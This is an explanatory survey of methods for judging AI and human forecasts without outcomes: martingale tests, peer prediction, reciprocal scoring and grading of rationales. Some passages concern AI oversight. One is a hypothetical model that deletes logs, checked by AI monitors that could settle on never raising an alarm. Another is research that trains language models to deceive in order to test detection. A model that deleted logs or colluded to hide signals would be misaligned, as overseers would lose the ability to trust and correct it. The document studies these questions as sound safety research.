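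*Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds* (Patton and Timmermann, 2011) compares forecasts made at different times before an event. Suppose a model forecasts the unemployment rate for many months, each one first five years ahead and then one month ahead. If the forecasts are rational, each late forecast equals the early one plus a revision that the early one could not predict. The variance of the late forecasts is then the variance of the early forecasts plus that of the revisions, so the one-month forecasts should vary at least as much as the five-year ones. If the five-year forecasts vary more, some of their variation cannot be information about unemployment.

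Clements, Rich and Tracy (2024) used Patton and Timmermann's method in *An Investigation into the Uncertainty Revision Process of Professional Forecasters* and found strong evidence that forecasters' stated uncertainty shrinks as the event approaches, as Bayesian learning predicts. But Patton and Timmermann warn that forecasts unrelated to the real economy can pass tests that don't use outcomes, like coherence checks.

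Augenblick and Rabin's own test is the easiest to apply to probabilities. They measure a forecast's movement by adding up its squared changes, and its uncertainty by π(1 − π), where π is the current probability. For a single revision from πₜ to πₜ₊₁,

movement − fall in uncertainty = (2πₜ − 1)(πₜ − πₜ₊₁).

The first factor depends only on the current forecast, and the second is zero on average because of the martingale property. Expected movement must therefore equal the expected fall in uncertainty. A forecaster who keeps revising a forecast without becoming more certain is revising it too much.

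For example, someone about to watch two tosses of a fair coin gives two heads a 25% chance, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first toss is heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a movement of 5/16 either way. If the first toss is tails, the forecast drops to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. The average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

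The ministry's 3% forecast has an uncertainty of 0.0291, so its total expected movement up to 2040 is also 0.0291. If the model's answer swung between 3% and 10% from month to month, each swing would add 0.0049, and six swings would exceed the amount expected over fourteen years. A rational forecast can sometimes move much more than average, so six swings would not prove that the model was updating badly. But there is at most a 5% chance that a rational forecast moves at least twenty times the expected amount, which would take about 119 such swings. Averaging over many questions makes the test much more precise.

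When Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than 3,000 people, they found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved too much on one question tended to move too much on others. On the betting exchange Betfair, price movement almost exactly matched the fall in uncertainty after the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

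Noise matters for language models too, since the same model may answer differently each time. Random error with variance σ² adds 2σ² to the apparent excess movement at each revision. If the ministry's readings had a standard deviation of 2 points, noise alone would add 0.0096 a year, or a third of the movement expected by 2040. Averaging 25 independent answers each month would reduce this to about 0.0004 a year.

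### The Martingale Score

These tests follow forecasts over months or years, but a language model can also change its answer within a minute as it reasons. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test whether the starting belief predicts those changes. They collect many steps of reasoning, each with a belief before and after it, and fit the line

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × starting belief + error.

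The estimate of β₁ is the Martingale Score, which should be close to zero if the martingale property holds. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, the expected change in a belief that starts at 80% is 5 points higher than in one that starts at 30%. The score ignores β₀, so a model that added 5 points to every forecast would score zero despite the upward drift.

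He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three kinds of question. Forecasting questions came from Metaculus and Polymarket, and opinion questions came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The third set asked whether an AI conference would accept a paper. The models either reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or debated with a copy of themselves. They did each with no special instructions, with instructions to think critically, and with instructions to argue only for their existing belief. This made 54 setups for chain of thought and 54 for debate. The averages below are calculated from the individual scores.

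| Subject | Chain of thought: average score | Positive scores | Debate: average score | Positive scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.04 | 18 of 18 | −0.01 | 6 of 18 |
| Opinions | 0.10 | 18 of 18 | 0.07 | 17 of 18 |
| Paper review | 0.06 | 15 of 18 | 0.14 | 18 of 18 |

With chain of thought, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. The three negative scores all came from paper review with instructions to argue only for the existing belief. Those instructions should have produced the most entrenchment, so there is reason to doubt that the score measures entrenchment well in paper review. In forecasting, none of the debate scores differed significantly from zero. Debate did worse in paper review, where its average score was more than twice that of chain of thought.

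On forecasting questions, setups with Martingale Scores further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores. On the fitted line for chain of thought, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to one above 0.25. These forecasters were therefore close to useless even when they showed no entrenchment, and the association may not hold among the much better ones available in late 2026. In paper review, He and colleagues found no such association, which they attribute to noisy acceptance decisions. The opinion questions have no correct answers, so the evidence that the score predicts accuracy comes only from the forecasting questions.

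### Whose belief, and compared with what?

The beliefs in this study came from a separate model, usually GPT-4o, which read the reasoning and assigned a probability for each step. It was instructed to give its own assessment as an independent observer, so the score partly reflects how the reasoning affected GPT-4o. Ratings from other judges, including two people who each rated about 20 problems, had correlations of 0.72 to 0.88 with GPT-4o's. The ratings are therefore fairly reproducible, but this doesn't show that they match the probabilities the reasoning model would have given if prompted.

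The judge also saw all the steps at once. If a confident conclusion influenced its rating of an early step, that rating would lean toward the later change. This would make the score positive even for a model that updated perfectly.

Random error in the starting belief has the opposite effect. When a reading is too high by chance, the next one will probably be lower, so high readings seem to predict falls. Suppose true starting beliefs have a standard deviation of 25 points across questions and the readings have an independent error of 5 points. A model with no entrenchment would then have an expected score of −0.05²/(0.25² + 0.05²), or about −0.04. This error would be enough to hide entrenchment as large as the average in forecasting with chain of thought. Debate's near-zero scores could therefore mean either that debate prevented entrenchment or that noise hid it.

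Even an accurately measured positive score doesn't show that the reasoning did harm. A model might start too cautiously, giving 60% to events that happen 80% of the time and 40% to events that happen 20% of the time. If reasoning moved those forecasts to 80% and 20%, its Martingale Score would be 2, far higher than any in the study, but its Brier score would improve from 0.20 to 0.16 because the reasoning had corrected its starting beliefs. He et al. also saw a small tendency for beliefs to move towards the truth during reasoning.

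Their models received no new information between the first belief and the last. A perfect reasoner would have drawn every conclusion from the available facts at once and had nothing to revise. Real reasoners need time, but a sound one still shouldn't be able to predict which way further thought will move its belief. A model could reason without bias and still ignore new evidence, such as next month's employment figures. They left learning from outside evidence to later work, partly because a model that searches for evidence may find the answer itself. A separate problem is that a model's written steps may not reflect how it reached its answer.

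### Asking the same question repeatedly

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) read probabilities directly from the network instead of using a judge. They asked a model to answer one multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in its context. Those answers contain no information from outside the model, so the average probability of each option should stay the same from one answer to the next.

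In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, the averages shifted markedly over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues suppressed most of this drift by first showing the model five answers it had given separately to the same question. They also reduced it by training the model to make its early probabilities match its later ones, which does not require knowing the correct answers.

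Less drift did not always mean better calibration. On a set of common-sense questions, showing the model five earlier answers raised its accuracy from 50% to 78%, but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 12.7 to 19.7 points. After the additional training, the gap was 6.7 points, compared with 10.7 for the original model asked once. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary for valid Bayesian inference but does not ensure calibration. Their method also stabilizes a model's beliefs whether or not they are true.

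### Forecasters who never learn

The easiest way to pass any of these tests is never to change a forecast. If the ministry's model gave a forecast of 3% every month whatever happened, it would have no predictable revisions, no excess movement and a Martingale Score of zero. A model that ignored only some of the news could also pass because, as Augenblick and Rabin point out, its forecasts would look like those of a rational person who had not seen that news. A person may be excused for missing a report, but the ministry can make sure that its model has read every relevant one.

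The ministry therefore also needs to test whether the model changes its forecast in response to news. It could give one copy of the model a report of a sharp cut in hiring and another a report of no cut, then ask both for a new forecast. If the model had rated the survey as informative beforehand but the two forecasts barely differed, it would be failing to use that evidence. Without waiting for the survey, the ministry could also ask for the chance of each report and check that the two forecasts, weighted by those chances, average 3%. This would resemble the expected-evidence check described earlier, which was a poor guide to accuracy.

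## Can forecasters be scored against one another?

Coherence checks and revision tests examine one forecaster at a time. The ministry could also ask ten models its question about 2040, and the company could have several AI monitors examine the model that might delete logs. Either could then score the answers against one another the same day. The cross-calibration test described earlier also compares forecasters, but only once outcomes are known.

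Economists designed most of these scoring methods for people, who may hide what they know or not bother to find out. The methods pay for reports that relate to other people's reports in a specified way, and are meant to make honest, careful answers earn the most. A language model has no use for money, so the score changes its answers only if a developer trains the model on it. Otherwise the score is just a measurement, and the ministry needs evidence that models with better scores are more accurate.

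### Predicting another report

The simplest method pays two people when their answers match, which can discourage them from reporting something the other is unlikely to know. Lehmann's 2024 review of more than 25 methods, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, illustrates this with a game in which two players label a picture. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should type "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species. In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, which can reward people for reporting uncommon knowledge.

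Suppose the company has two monitors examine separate samples of its model's past sessions. Everyone accepts a 20% chance that the model is prone to deleting logs. A monitor finds a suspicious sign 60% of the time if the model is prone to this and 10% of the time if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, a monitor that has found a sign should put the chance that the other has found one at 40%, and a monitor that has found nothing should put it at 15%.

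If the company paid for matching answers, a monitor that had found a sign would do better to hide it, since the other has probably found nothing. Peer prediction instead turns each report into a forecast of the other report. "Sign" becomes a forecast of 40% and "nothing" becomes 15%, and the payment is 1 minus the squared error. If the other monitor is honest, the expected payments are:

| What the monitor found | Reports "sign" | Reports "nothing" |
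|---|---|---|
| A sign | 0.7600 | 0.6975 |
| Nothing | 0.8100 | 0.8725 |

An honest report scores 0.0625 higher in both cases, which is the squared difference between 40% and 15%. The company never has to learn whether the model is prone to deleting logs, but it needs to know all the probabilities in advance.

Two honest monitors score 0.85 each on average. A pair that never raises an alarm scores highest, with each monitor getting 0.9775 when both always report "nothing". A monitor that switched to "sign" would score only 0.84, so always reporting "nothing" is an equilibrium, meaning that neither monitor can gain by changing its report alone. Always reporting "sign" is another equilibrium, though each monitor scores only 0.64. In both equilibria, the reports contain no information about the sessions.

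Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment in which people played a simple version of this game repeatedly and soon coordinated on dishonest reports that paid more, while people on a fixed fee were more truthful. Coordinating was easy in this game and honest answers took no effort, so a fixed fee might do worse when a good answer takes work. In some later versions, each person answers several questions and honesty is the best-paid equilibrium, but these versions are harder to explain, and few experiments have tested them.

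### Surprisingly common answers

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, works without the company knowing the probabilities. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how often the others will give each answer. The payment for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual frequency to its predicted frequency, where the predicted frequency is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Respondents receive a second payment for accurate predictions.

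Suppose the company uses hundreds of honest monitors and the model is prone to deleting logs. About 60% of the monitors report a sign of this. Those that found a sign predicted that 40% would report one, and the rest predicted 15%, so the geometric mean of the predictions is 27%. Reporting "sign" scores log(0.60/0.27), or 0.80, and reporting "nothing" scores −0.55. If the model isn't prone to deleting logs, "sign" scores −0.50 and "nothing" scores 0.09. A monitor that has found a sign assigns a 60% chance to the model being prone to deleting logs, so its expected score is 0.28 if it reports the sign and −0.29 if it hides it.

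This scoring works if the group is large, the others are honest, and everyone starts from the same beliefs and interprets evidence in the same way. Most experiments have not tested the scoring itself, because the researchers told people that honesty would pay best. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method and finds that it works. In one study, people gave away 44% of their earnings when the donation was real, but claimed they would give 77% when it was hypothetical. When they were told that honesty paid best, the hypothetical figure fell to 47%. In a rare test without that assurance, participants saw only their scores, and they claimed to recognise fewer invented names as the survey went on.

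Lehmann also describes a study that used the method to score experts' forecasts of energy prices. Experts who predicted that oil prices in Australia would rise by 11–25% scored well, as did those who predicted 51% or more. Those who predicted 26–50% got a negative score, even though their forecast would be at least as accurate as one of the other two whatever the outcome.

### Replacing the outcome with an estimate

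Proxy scoring rules apply an ordinary scoring rule, such as the Brier score, but replace the outcome with an estimate based on the other forecasts. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) uses the average of those forecasts, moved further from 50%, because the average tends to be too close to 50% when each forecaster has only part of the evidence. The estimate has to be right on average. Suppose nine models give a 3% chance of dislocations, a tenth gives 10%, and the true probability is 10%. If the proxy is the plain average of the other forecasts, the tenth model receives a penalty of 0.0049, while the nine incorrect models receive almost none.

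Scoring forecasters against one another has had mixed results in practice. Lehmann reports on a 2023 study of two past forecasting tournaments. The study scored settled questions against their outcomes and the rest against a proxy. The combined score predicted forecasters' final accuracy better than their track records did, especially when few questions had settled. But proxy scores predicted accuracy extremely well in one tournament and barely at all in the other, and the study did not explain why.

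Surrogate scoring rules correct for a proxy that is sometimes wrong. Let e₀ be the chance that the proxy is yes when the truth is no, and e₁ the chance that it is no when the truth is yes. Let S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) be the usual penalties for a forecast p. If the proxy is yes, the penalty is

[(1 − e₀)S(p, 1) − e₁S(p, 0)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁),

and if it is no, the 1s and 0s change places in the numerator. Suppose a model labels outcomes and is wrong 20% of the time either way, roughly as often as GPT-5.6 Luna was with test sessions. A forecast of 90% for an event that happens should have a Brier score of 0.01. The corrected score is −0.257 when the label is yes and 1.077 when it is no, and these average 0.01 because the label is yes 80% of the time. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) defines the method by this property of giving the right score on average. A single score says very little.

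When nobody knows the error rates, surrogate scoring estimates them from everyone's predictions on many questions. According to *Replication Markets* (2020), a participant's average surrogate score then converges to the average Brier score under certain assumptions, including that errors are independent given the outcome. Lehmann describes a test on past forecasting data that ranked forecasters by five such methods, including proxy and surrogate scoring, and kept only the top tenth. Combining their forecasts slightly improved accuracy in many of the data sets.

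### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide accurate forecasters into two teams and ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast. The prize shrinks as the prediction's squared distance from that median grows.

Scoring forecasters against one another also has equilibria in which they do little or no work. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize if they all give the same figure for deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. But if two of them know that the third always does the modelling, and expect careful work to lead everyone to the same figure, the only equilibrium left is for all three to say 500 million.

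A forecaster might also ignore useful information that the other team is unlikely to have, such as an untranslated article. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. But 50 copies of one model using the same search tool could easily all miss it.

Karger and colleagues tested the method against real outcomes by having 1,284 people forecast ten quantities about four weeks ahead, including COVID-19 cases and oil prices. One group competed for prizes based on outcomes, another for prizes based on closeness to superforecasters' answers, and a third had no reward for accuracy. The groups' median scores, in that order, were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34, where lower is better. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the scores were −0.61, −0.51 and −0.32, and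 the gap between the two groups with accuracy prizes was statistically significant.

Reciprocal scoring therefore motivated people almost as well as real outcomes did. But the superforecasters were competing for prizes based on outcomes, so the people predicting their forecasts had a reference tied to the truth. The experiment did not test two teams that had only each other to predict.

In a second study, in August 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how many lives 13 American policies would save during the pandemic. The teams did not communicate, yet their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Nobody can check those rankings directly, because that would require knowing how many people would have died with and without each policy. But the forecasters also predicted total deaths. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, against just under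 379,000 reported. For 2021 it was about 110,000, and the country had reported almost 317,000 by the end of September. Independent teams can evidently agree closely on one question while sharing a large error on a related one.

Forecasts of existential risks, such as an engineered pandemic that kills everyone, are especially hard to reward based on outcomes. Lehmann points out that a forecaster who can collect a prize only if the disaster doesn't happen has a reason to report a risk of zero. In their later report on such risks, Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring because teams could find out within days how well they had predicted each other's 25-year forecasts. They would also pair every question that will take years to settle with a reciprocal question. As the long-term questions settle, researchers could check whether people who predict each other well also predict events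 well.

### Markets that settle themselves

In the design that Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose, forecasters take turns and can see all earlier forecasts. After each turn the market closes with a fixed probability, and the last forecast takes the place of the outcome. If a forecaster moves the market from q₀ to q and the last forecast is r, the payment is

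r log(q/q₀) + (1 − r) log[(1 − q)/(1 − q₀)].

A forecaster who moves the forecast of dislocations from 3% to 8% gains 0.050 if the market's final forecast is 10% and loses 0.022 if it is 3%. Repeating the previous forecast always earns zero, so forecasters gain nothing by all agreeing on an uninformative number. The last few forecasters get a flat fee because they are too close to the end for the final forecast to be a good stand-in for the truth.

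Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if forecasters start from the same beliefs, each has information that is independent of the others' given the truth, and the final forecaster has a lot of it. For monitors like those in the earlier example, the final forecaster needs 33 further independent signals before the paper's formula guarantees that a monitor's expectation of the final forecast is within 1 percentage point of the monitor's own belief.

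Lehmann describes two experiments with simpler markets that pay out at a closing or average price. In the first, people predicted the share of black balls in an urn, and the market was as accurate as an ordinary prediction market. However, many participants failed the comprehension check and may have treated the two markets as the same. In the second, which had 78 participants, the simpler markets did slightly worse than an ordinary prediction market and were no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

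### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to written answers. One model, the source, answers a question, and so does another, the target. A third model, which they call the expert, estimates the probability of the target's answer with and without seeing the source's. The source scores

log P(target's answer given source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

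If the source's answer doubles the probability, it scores log 2, or 0.69. The idea is that someone who understands a problem can help predict both right answers and other people's mistakes. The answers included several hundred words of reasoning, so the score depends mostly on that reasoning and only slightly on the conclusion.

Qiu and colleagues first made Llama-3.1-8B less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert that produced the scores had no special training and only 0.135 billion parameters, compared with Llama's 8 billion. Training on a model's direct judgments of which answers were good worked less well, even when that model had 7 billion parameters.

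They also tested whether scores could separate honest answers from deceptive ones. A judge did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction tended to improve as the size gap grew, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on the source because it cannot solve the problem itself, so a misleading answer does more harm. But the trend is uneven. When honest and deceptive versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered the same questions, the honest one scored higher 80% of the time with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, 77% with 1.5 billion, 44% with 3 billion and 74% with 7 billion.

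Honesty and accuracy can differ, and the accuracy results favour the judge when it is capable. The table shows the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters in the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
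| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues note that correlations with a right-or-wrong result tend to be low. But with the largest expert, answers with higher peer prediction scores were less likely to be correct. They recommend choosing the expert by its results on a small set of questions with known answers, so the method still needs some outcomes.

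The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The questions came from academic tests, and none were forecasts. A question about employment in 2040 has little in common with a mathematics problem, so the ministry shouldn't assume that the better results apply to it.

### When forecasters make the same mistakes

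Every method in this section relies on how reports relate to one another. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may agree because they share a source, like forecasters who copy the same market price. This problem would be extreme for self-reports from ten copies of the company's model.

Qiu and colleagues tested what happens when misleading answers are common. With four Llama participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive participant scored worse than the honest ones, but when two or three were deceptive, they scored better. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored better when two participants were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. A larger size gap between the participants and the expert also helped honest answers in tests with models from different families or with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models. The score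 therefore measures more than similarity to the majority. But the deceptive models were mostly following an instruction to deceive. Honest models that had learned the same false belief, along with the usual arguments for it, would help an expert predict one another's answers just as models with a true belief would.

Surrogate scoring can fail badly when models share errors. Suppose several models are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors were independent, two of them would agree 68% of the time. If they share most of their errors, they might agree 90% of the time. A method that assumed independence would then estimate each model's accuracy at about 95%, because 0.95² + 0.05² is about 0.9. Adding more questions would reduce the estimate's statistical uncertainty without correcting this error.

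Proxy and reciprocal scoring penalise an accurate forecaster who departs from a shared error, and a self-resolving market passes the error on to the final forecast. The Bayesian truth serum can do better if a minority recognises the error. Suppose 70% of respondents give a wrong answer and expect 90% of people to give the same answer. The other 30% know the right answer but expect 80% of people to get it wrong. The right answer is more common than predicted, 30% against about 12%, and earns 0.89, while the wrong one earns −0.22. If everyone makes the mistake and expects everyone else to make it, the wrong answer earns zero and the scores don't reveal the error. A related method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Lehmann reports that it beat majority voting in its original tests but was not significantly better in a later study.

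Adding a forecaster with different information improves a combined forecast much more than adding similar ones. Suppose ten models' errors, measured against the true probabilities, have equal variance and a correlation of 0.6. Averaging the ten cuts the error variance to 64% of a single model's, and adding ninety more would cut it only to 60%. Adding instead one equally accurate forecaster with independent errors, and weighting it properly, would cut it to 39%. The ministry could add a labour economist or a statistical model built on employment data. It could also give its models separate sets of documents, although they would still share what they learned in training.

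To know how much it gains from using ten models, the ministry would have to measure the correlation between their errors. Multiple-choice questions with known answers are a simpler test than comparing forecasts with outcomes, which can mislead because two perfect forecasters of a coin toss would both say 50% and have identical errors. Suppose two models both answer a four-option question wrongly, and the three wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. If their errors were independent, they would pick the same wrong option a third of the time. A much higher rate would show that the models share mistakes. A low rate would be only weak evidence that their errors about 2040 will be independent, because models that make different mistakes about known facts may still share a mistaken assumption about how quickly employers will adopt AI.

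## Does sound reasoning show that a forecast is reliable?

If ten models share a mistaken assumption about how quickly employers will adopt AI, comparing their numbers won't expose it, but reading their explanations might. The ministry can check whether a model's sources are sound, whether it used a base rate, how it handled opposing evidence, and whether its conclusion follows. It can also ask why the answer was 3% and not 10%. These checks can find a specific error in a single forecast. It is an empirical question whether forecasts that pass them are more accurate, and most of the evidence so far comes from human forecasters.

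### One forecast under inspection

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, studied a ten-month tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Their appendix, *Supplementary Examples and Analyses*, reproduces one participant's explanation at length. In November, the participant gave a 15% chance that a no-fly zone over any part of Syria would be officially announced before 1 March 2015.

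The participant argued that a no-fly zone would require either the Assad government's cooperation or the destruction of Syria's air defences, and that both were unlikely. Enforcing the zone would take hundreds of American aircraft and cost about $1 billion a month. The zone would also go beyond President Obama's pledges and, unlike earlier zones in Libya, Iraq and Bosnia, had no UN mandate.

An inspector could start by checking the facts. Iraq is a doubtful precedent because the Security Council never explicitly authorised the no-fly zones there. The United States, Britain and France relied on a resolution that does not mention no-fly zones. So governments had already announced such a zone without a clear mandate, which weakens the argument.

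The explanation contains no base rate. The inspector could count how often governments that discussed a no-fly zone went on to announce one within four months. But there are few such cases, and the answer would depend on which discussions the inspector included.

More seriously, the argument is about what it would take to enforce a zone, while the question asks about an announcement covering any part of Syria. A government could announce a zone along the Turkish border before destroying any air defences. Even if every step were right, the argument would support a probability that a zone is enforced, which is less likely than an announcement.

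All the evidence in the explanation supports the same conclusion. Turkey's government was calling for a no-fly zone at the time, but the participant mentions Turkey only as an opponent of any deal that would strengthen Assad.

Finally, the explanation gives no reason to forecast 15% rather than 5% or 30%. Another participant rated it "very useful" and lowered her own forecast from 30% to 15%.

Nobody announced a no-fly zone, so the change cut her squared error from 0.09 to 0.0225. The flaws in the argument all suggested that a no-fly zone was more likely than the argument implied, yet an even lower forecast would have scored better. One outcome can't show whether the inspector's criticisms were wrong or the participant was lucky.

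### What accurate forecasters write

Researchers need thousands of explanations and forecasts to test whether good explanations go with accurate forecasts. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) used software to score explanations from several forecasting tournaments. One score estimated the probability that an explanation used a comparison class, a group of similar past cases that can supply a base rate. For example, one person forecasting whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile in the summer of 2019 wrote that Kim Jong Un seeks attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last such launch had been in 2017, which is a step towards a base rate.

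A second score measured dialectical complexity, which is high when a writer weighs conflicting views. A third measured elaborative complexity, which is high when a writer gives many reasons for one view. Karvetski and colleagues averaged each person's scores over all their questions, then compared the averages with accuracy.

The first data set covered 485 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, who answered about 57 questions each in 2019. Accuracy correlated at 0.18 with comparison classes, 0.20 with dialectical complexity and 0.11 with elaborative complexity. The second data set came from the Good Judgment Project, the tournament team that first identified superforecasters. Over 1,948 forecaster-years, accuracy correlated at 0.32 with comparison classes and 0.28 with dialectical complexity.

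If both measures followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.32 would mean that, of two people picked at random, the one who used comparison classes more would also be more accurate about 60% of the time. With a correlation of 0.18, it would be 56%.

The length of the explanations accounts for part of this. In the first data set, forecasts with longer explanations were slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.12), and length correlated above 0.7 with the scores for comparison classes and complexity. Controlling for length would reduce the 0.18 correlation to about 0.14. The Good Judgment data also mix untrained people working alone with superforecasters working in teams. The project's training told people to look for comparison classes, so the 0.32 correlation partly reflects differences between these groups.

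Some features did not correlate consistently with accuracy. For words such as "maybe" and "perhaps", the correlation was 0.17 in the first data set but only 0.03 in the second.

People's own reports of how they reasoned predicted accuracy less well than their text did. In the last year of the project, participants could tick a box to say they had used a comparison class. Ticking the box correlated with accuracy at 0.15, compared with 0.33 for the software's score. The two measures correlated with each other at only 0.29.

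All these figures describe a person's habits over dozens of questions. The ministry has one explanation for one forecast, so it should expect a weaker relationship between reasoning and accuracy. It also can't simply reject every explanation that lacks a statistic, because *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found statistical reasoning in only 19% of tournament explanations, compared with causal reasoning in 77%.

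### Rewarding people for their reasoning

Features that correlate with accuracy may stop doing so once people are rewarded for them. Chang and colleagues tested this by giving 1,850 participants the same training and randomly assigning them to be judged on the accuracy of their forecasts, the quality of their process, or both equally.

Half of the process score was based on behaviour that had correlated with accuracy in three earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half was based on ratings by trained forecasters. About eleven of them rated each explanation on how useful it was and how well it applied the training.

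The table shows results for each group's average forecast on 135 questions. Chang and colleagues add up the squared errors for all possible answers, as Brier did, so the table halves their figures. The last column shows how often raters changed their own forecasts after reading an explanation.

| Judged on | Brier score | Readers who changed their forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.139 | 8.2% |
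| Both | 0.149 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.165 | 10.6% |

The first and last groups' Brier scores differed by a modest 0.23 standard deviations, and the gap grew over the season. The gap was smaller for individual participants than for the group averages. The people judged on their reasoning wrote the most persuasive explanations but made the least accurate forecasts. Their explanations didn't mislead readers, though, since about 85% of the changes that readers made in every group were in the right direction.

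Participants with higher-rated explanations did tend to have better (lower) Brier scores, with a correlation of −0.27 according to the appendix. But the process group's advantage in ratings disappeared once the analysis controlled for the length of the explanations and the number of training concepts the writers said they had used. Participants could raise their ratings by writing more, without forecasting any better.

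Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a different process score might have worked better, but theirs was based on three years of data about what accurate forecasters did, and few organisations will have anything as good. A developer who trains a model on grades for its explanations gives it the same incentive. A certifier who then used similar grades as evidence of accuracy would probably overrate the model.

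### Intelligence standards

Intelligence agencies have long had to judge forecasts before their outcomes are known. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman say in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* that many people in US intelligence resist scientific measurement of accuracy and prefer critical review. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) has set official criteria for such reviews since 2007. It followed the intelligence failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction.

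The directive's nine standards require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives, among other things. Reviewers mark a report on each standard, usually from "poor" to "excellent". According to *the odni rating scale issues abound* (van Gelder, 2019), the official guidance calls for two reviewers to agree on the marks and a third to check them. One standard requires accurate judgments, but reviewers can't fully assess accuracy until the outcome is known.

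Gideon Manger and Sanne van der Weide tested whether the marks correlate with accuracy, in RIEAS's *Journal of European and American Intelligence Studies* (2025). They started with 248 reports by trainee analysts in the Dutch armed forces and kept 105. Of those they excluded, 92 described a situation without predicting anything. Two raters marked the reports on seven of the standards, excluding accuracy, for a total between 0 and 21. The raters agreed closely on a trial set of ten reports before dividing up the rest.

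Reports with higher marks were more likely to predict correctly whether the event would happen. Reports that gave odds of 50–50 and reports that turned out wrong both had significantly lower marks than successful predictions. But the marks correlated only weakly with the accuracy of the stated probabilities.

The ministry needs the second kind of accuracy. Forecasts of 3% and 20% both predict no major dislocations, so they would count as equally successful if none occurred, but they might call for very different policies. The weak correlation could be partly due to luck, because each report made only one forecast, and a single outcome is little evidence of whether a probability was accurate. The stronger result may also be too favourable, because the raters were marking reports about real events that had already been decided, and knowing what happened could have influenced their marks.

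### Grading AI forecasters

A language model can grade thousands of explanations in the time a review team needs to grade a few. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a model graded AI forecasters on five things: their choice of sources, the evidence they took from those sources, how they combined that evidence, whether the final probability followed from the reasoning, and whether they recognised uncertainty. People graded 170 of the same forecasts without seeing the model's grades. The average difference between their grades and the model's was less than half a point on a scale with a maximum of 4.

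GPT-5 was much better than the other models at combining evidence and at giving a probability that followed from it, and it also made better forecasts. The result is encouraging, but the comparison covers only a few models, and a strong model may write better explanations and forecast better for separate reasons. The comparison also doesn't show that the better-explained of two GPT-5 forecasts is likely to be more accurate.

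*TRACE* (2026) is a larger comparison that uses questions with known answers. It scores reasoning by how far it contains the parts of an argument that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin distinguished, such as evidence and the principle linking it to a claim. Across 273 model-benchmark pairs, the average score correlated with accuracy at 0.74, and for each of the seven models the correlation was above 0.78. But the correlations for individual models compare a model's results on different benchmarks, so they may only reflect that models write more complete arguments about easier subjects. That would not help the ministry tell good answers from bad ones on a single subject.

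*Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) gives a better reason to assess a model's reasoning as well as its accuracy. It grades the reasoning only in the model's most confident answers. Models with indistinguishable accuracy on a benchmark could differ significantly in their grades, and those with higher grades on one benchmark tended to do better on others. The grades may therefore help predict how a model will perform on new subjects. However, these were reasoning benchmarks, and good reasoning leads to the right answer more reliably in mathematics than in election forecasting.

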